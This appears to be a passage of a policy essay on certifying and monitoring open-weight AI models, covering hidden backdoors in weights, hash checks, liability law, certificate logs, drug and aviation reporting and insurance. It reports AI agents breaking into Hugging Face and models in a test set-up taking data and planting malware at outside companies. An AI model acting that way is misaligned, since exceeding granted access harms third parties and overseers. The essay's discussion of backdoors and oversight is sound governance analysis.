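People can't inspect a model's public weights the way they can inspect public code. A programmer who opened the script in the fake OpenAI repository could have seen that it fetched a command from a website and ran it. GLM-5.2's weights are 750 billion numbers, and a person can't find a rule such as "add a backdoor when this phrase appears" by reading them, because its effect would usually be spread over a great many numbers. Comparing two versions doesn't help much either. If a supplier trains GLM-5.2 further on medical notes, a huge number of weights may change slightly, and the list of changes doesn't reveal what the model has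 learned.

The developer's own materials could reveal more, but outsiders rarely get them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models but not the information behind their architecture and training. Open-source programmers normally publish their source code, while users of open-weight models often get only the finished product.

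So a model's many users can observe what it does but can only guess at what its developer or an intruder intended. They may also get fewer clues than Freund did. The xz backdoor ran extra code that slowed logins. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word whether or not a hidden trigger is present, so users would have no delay to notice and would have to come across the harmful output itself.

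Supporters of open weights reply, with good reason, that anyone who has the weights can test the model in depth and repeat other people's tests on exactly the same version. Outsiders such as Irregular already make use of this access. Customers of a closed model can do much less, no matter how many of them there are.

These tests take more money and skill than reading a script. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 needs 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, whereas Freund found the xz backdoor with free tools. Specialists also tend to test famous models. However many laboratories tested GLM-5.2, their results would not cover every altered copy uploaded under a similar name.

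The hospital can easily deal with part of this problem by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes if even one weight does. If the hospital's copy has the same hash as the file Z.ai published, every test that others have run on that file applies to the hospital's copy too. A supplier's medical version will have a different hash, so the hospital will have to find out who, if anyone, has tested that version.

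## Can certificates and deployers' experience be combined without each weakening the other?

A hospital that once paid doctors to grade 300 discharge letters written by an AI model may skip that check for a new model that has a certificate. That saves money if the certifier tested the new model on similar letters. If the certifier tested only how much the model would help a hacker, nobody has checked its letters, and patients could be worse off than without the certificate. How often this happens depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong.

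### A minimum standard and the threat of lawsuits

Governments can make people careful by requiring precautions in advance or by making them pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so a single rule is too strict for some and too lax for others. The threat of lawsuits deters too little because some victims never sue and some defendants can't pay.

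An example with invented numbers shows why. A small clinic and a large hospital start using the same model. Without a check, each has a 10% chance of a serious failure. A basic check costs $10,000 and cuts the chance to 4%, and a thorough one costs $40,000 and cuts it to 1%. A failure would cause $300,000 of harm at the clinic and $3 million at the hospital, and victims sue successfully half the time.

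| Rule | Clinic's check | Hospital's check | Average cost of checks and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must do a thorough check; no lawsuits | Thorough | Thorough | $56,500 |
| Lawsuits only | None | Thorough | $50,000 |
| Everyone must do a basic check; lawsuits allowed | Basic | Thorough | $46,000 |
| Everyone must do a basic check, which bars lawsuits | Basic | Basic | $76,000 |

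With lawsuits only, the clinic expects to pay $15,000 if it does nothing and $16,000 if it does the basic check, so it does nothing. A requirement makes the clinic do the basic check, while the threat of lawsuits still pushes the hospital to do more. In the last row, the check works like a certificate that also protects its holder in court. The hospital then has no financial reason to go beyond the minimum, and the result is worse than with lawsuits alone.

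In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell lists what should decide the balance between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A hospital knows its own letters better than any regulator does, which favours liability for errors in them. The case for checks in advance is stronger with cyberattacks, because paying for $1 billion of damage would bankrupt most companies, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used.

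### Do users take less care after approval?

The best-known evidence comes from safety caps on medicine bottles. In 1972 the FDA required them on aspirin and some other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi argued that the caps could fail if parents left them off or gave children more access to the bottles. His later *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* reports no downward shift in poisonings from products with the caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributes this partly to parents becoming less careful.

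The US Consumer Product Safety Commission disagrees about the caps. Its *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) estimates that they may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The commission was defending its own rules, but it counted deaths, which can fall even if the number of poisonings does not.

A cap also differs from a certificate, since parents left caps off partly because they were hard to open. The rise in poisonings from uncapped bottles is closer to the worry about AI, which is that a hospital might relax after buying a certified model and then check a supplier's altered version just as lightly.

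There is little evidence on this question for AI itself. In the survey of people who load models from hubs such as Hugging Face, 39 of 53 said automatic scanners would make them more comfortable, but nobody measured whether they then skipped their own checks.

### Should a certificate protect its holder in court?

US law already gives some approved products this protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's full premarket approval shields the maker of a medical device from certain lawsuits under state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. A year later the court refused to give makers of brand-name drugs similar protection, although the FDA approves their warning labels. Evidence suggests that makers of medical devices introduce fewer new products in the categories where patients sue, but that the lawsuits also lead them to develop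 safer ones.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify AI developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The proposal is attractive because a developer can't control everything its customers do, and the protection gives it a reason to accept outside inspection.

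California's SB 813 originally offered much broader protection. Under the March 2025 version, certification was a defence to any claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of that version, gives the hypothetical example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also warned that deployers would have an incentive not to examine a certified model, because ignorance would protect them from a charge of intentional harm.

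Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. That is a good argument for using independent experts, but not for taking away injured people's claims. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it met a respected standard. The Institute for Law & AI called legal safe harbours "a risky strategy", because nobody is sure how large the risks are or which precautions work.

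The bill's author first agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence, and it did not cover deployers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that the presumption was later removed too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer or deployer has to hire a verifier, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from 2029, a companion law bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law.

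Connecticut has made a similar choice. From July 2027 it will approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* explains that their assessments can be evidence in some civil cases but give no safe harbour. CBIA, a state business association, objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that this makes the programme less valuable to companies that want legal certainty. The objection is reasonable, because a developer that gains nothing in court may not volunteer, but customers can create demand by asking for the assessment. California's rule seems the better compromise, since a careful developer can show a jury its audit and a deployer still has reason to look for faults.

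### Web certificates and public logs

Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and each authority can vouch for almost any site, so one bad authority endangers everyone. In the summer of 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept the Google traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. An Iranian Gmail user raised the alarm in late August after Chrome rejected the certificate, because DigiNotar was not on the browser's built-in list of authorities that Google's own sites used. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

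Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these receipts since 2018. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in their name.

Users don't have to trust whoever runs a log. The log computes a hash of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one hash is left. Changing any earlier entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the log needs to supply only about log₂(n) hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

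In 2015 Google found in public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Outsiders quickly found more, and the company eventually counted over 2,600. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018, after giving websites months to replace them.

A public log helps only if somebody checks it. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian authority issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, which itself offers customers a service that monitors these logs. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025.

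### Medicines after approval

Accelerated approval requires a drug's maker to complete a further trial, but that requirement is only as effective as the FDA's power to enforce it. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress has since given the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing such drugs.

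The FDA combines two sources of evidence on drug safety. The first is reports of serious side effects, which manufacturers must pass on and doctors and patients may submit voluntarily. The second is the Sentinel system, which Congress ordered in 2007 and which searches patient records for signs of harm. Insurers and health systems keep these records on their own computers in a common format. They run a program the FDA sends them and return summary counts, so the agency can study tens of millions of patients without collecting their files.

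Sentinel can also correct a false alarm. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot version compared new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older drug, and found that bleeding in the brain and gut was about twice as common with warfarin. Doctors had probably been reporting bleeding with dabigatran more often because the drug was new. A later, larger FDA study also found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but, unlike the pilot, found more bleeding in the gut.

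Hospitals using GLM-5.2 could do something similar. Each could run the same program on its own letters and return only the number of letters and the number of corrected doses. These counts would give error rates, which complaints alone can't provide, as long as the hospitals agreed on what counts as an error.

### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

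The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to prevent such failures. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports.

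Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. NASA can send out warnings but can't ground an aircraft. In November 2018 a 737 MAX captain used the reporting system to complain that the flight manual was inadequate, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

| System | What it pools | Who must report | Who can withdraw approval |
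|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Every new web certificate | Authorities, or browsers reject their certificates | Browser makers |
| FDA reports and Sentinel | Side effects and patient records | Manufacturers; Sentinel's partners answer the FDA's queries | The FDA |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anonymous accounts of near misses | Nobody, but reporters gain some protection | The FAA, separately |

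### Staged trust in Utah

In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and checks a weekly sample after that. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

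The permission thus expands as evidence accumulates. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%. These limits would be far too loose for chemotherapy but are reasonable for acne creams, where the likely harm is a rash. But the first 500 patients might include few pregnant women, for whom doctors avoid some acne creams.

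The later samples have to be large enough for the physician to notice a change. If the AI began making mistakes in 1% of prescriptions and the physician checked 20 a week, the physician would see a mistake every five weeks on average. The count should also start again if Nolla replaces the underlying model, since the first 500 patients are evidence about the old one. Doctors in other states will learn from the pilot only if Utah or Nolla publishes the errors.

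### Sharing AI incidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. This happened because a contractor had mistakenly given a test set-up internet access. The models took data from one company and left malware at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Their claim is too strong for the Hugging Face breach, which the victim announced first, but it fits Anthropic's case well. Freedman also has an interest, since he runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a verifier under it.

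The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty would cover only critical incidents at developers, so it would not help a bank that caught its agent sending a customer's details to the wrong address. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for outside researchers who report them, and a way to pass reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Sharing reports this way matters because the same prompt often defeats the safeguards on several companies' models.

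Deployers have good reasons not to report failures, because a report could reveal customers' data or give a plaintiff evidence. The aviation system addresses this by putting a neutral body between the reporter and the regulator. A bank could send such a body the model's hash, the model's instructions and an account of what went wrong, and the body would remove the bank's name before sharing the report. The protection should cover the act of reporting but leave injured customers free to sue, or it would become the liability shield that California rejected.

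### A clearinghouse for auditors

A neutral body could also choose the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Currently, developers test their own models or pick the firm that does.

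Gujarat's pollution audits support this design, because auditors there reported far more truthfully once a central fund paid them and the researchers assigned them at random. But the factories had no choice about being audited, whereas developers would choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fee, so one with something to hide could stay out, and buyers might not notice. The experiment also included rechecks of a fifth of the readings, and a clearinghouse would need an equivalent, such as a second team repeating some of the tests.

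Anthropic's position has changed on this point. Its June 2026 framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), suggested exploring licences for evaluators and pooled funding to keep them independent of any one developer. The draft bill that Politico published in October would require evaluators only to register.

### Insurers who certify first

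An insurer has a more direct reason to find dangerous models, since it pays for some of the harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. A developer that passes can buy insurance for its agents. One of the founders told Fortune (2025) that insurers track where things go wrong and can insist on precautions, so customers' experience would help shape the certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

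Uptake is still modest. The audit firm Schellman was the first to be accredited to collect evidence for AIUC-1, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. The best-known customer is ElevenLabs, whose technology runs over three million voice agents for jobs such as customer support. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the company's statement that the certificate let leading insurers cover AI-specific risks for the first time. That shows insurers find the certificate useful, but there is not yet a long record of insurance claims to show whether certified agents fail less often.

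AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that losses on bad agents keep it honest. That incentive is stronger when the cover is larger. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year for cover of up to $5 million, safe agents never cause a claim, and each dangerous agent has a 5% chance a year of doing $50 million of harm. The insurer gains $50,000 a year on each safe agent and loses an average of $200,000 on each dangerous one, so it profits from certifying every applicant as long as fewer than one in five is dangerous. If the same premium covered the full $50 million, the limit would be one in 50.

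Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report, that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that can't be held liable has little reason to buy insurance against lawsuits, and its insurer has little reason to inspect it.

### What it costs, and who can take a model back

Combining the two systems means paying for both. A $300,000 evaluation, a plausible price given what Common Criteria evaluations cost, would take 10% of revenue from a developer that earns $3 million a year and 0.01% from one that earns $3 billion. Pooled funding with fees in proportion to revenue would help small developers, but large ones would then be paying to examine their competitors. Duplicate rules would raise costs further. The Business Software Alliance opposed the California laws because it expected them to fragment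 regulation while national and international standards were still developing. The final SB 813 requires the state to accept reports prepared for similar rules where practicable.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection, that a seven-member state commission couldn't know enough about health, finance, transport and other fields to write safety standards for all of them. Legislators replaced the commission with an agency advised by working groups. The problem remains, but hospitals and banks could supply much of the missing knowledge by bringing their own incident records.

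Waiting for a certificate also does harm if the model is good. Suppose GLM-5.2 would prevent one serious error in every 500 letters. At 20,000 letters a year, a month's delay would mean about three serious errors that the hospital could have avoided. Staged permission reduces this harm, because the hospital can start with drafts that a doctor approves while the certifier finishes its work. A single mistaken refusal does more damage if the certifier can block a model for everyone, as Fable's users found when they lost it for 19 days. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory only for catastrophic dangers and leave it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. A hospital could then still use a model that a verifier had judged poor at another organisation's paperwork.

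Withdrawing approval is harder for open-weight models than for the older products. Browser makers could stop trusting Symantec's certificates because browsers update themselves, and the FDA can reach pharmacies. If a certifier found a hidden trigger in GLM-5.2, it could publish the file's hash, and Hugging Face and the hosting companies could stop offering that file. A hospital's software could check its own copy against a list of withdrawn hashes every day. Since 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation has offered a tool for signing model files, which lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

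None of this would catch a retrained copy whose supplier did not disclose its origin, because the copy has a different hash. An attacker who wanted the model for its hacking skills would ignore the list. Testing for that danger has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.
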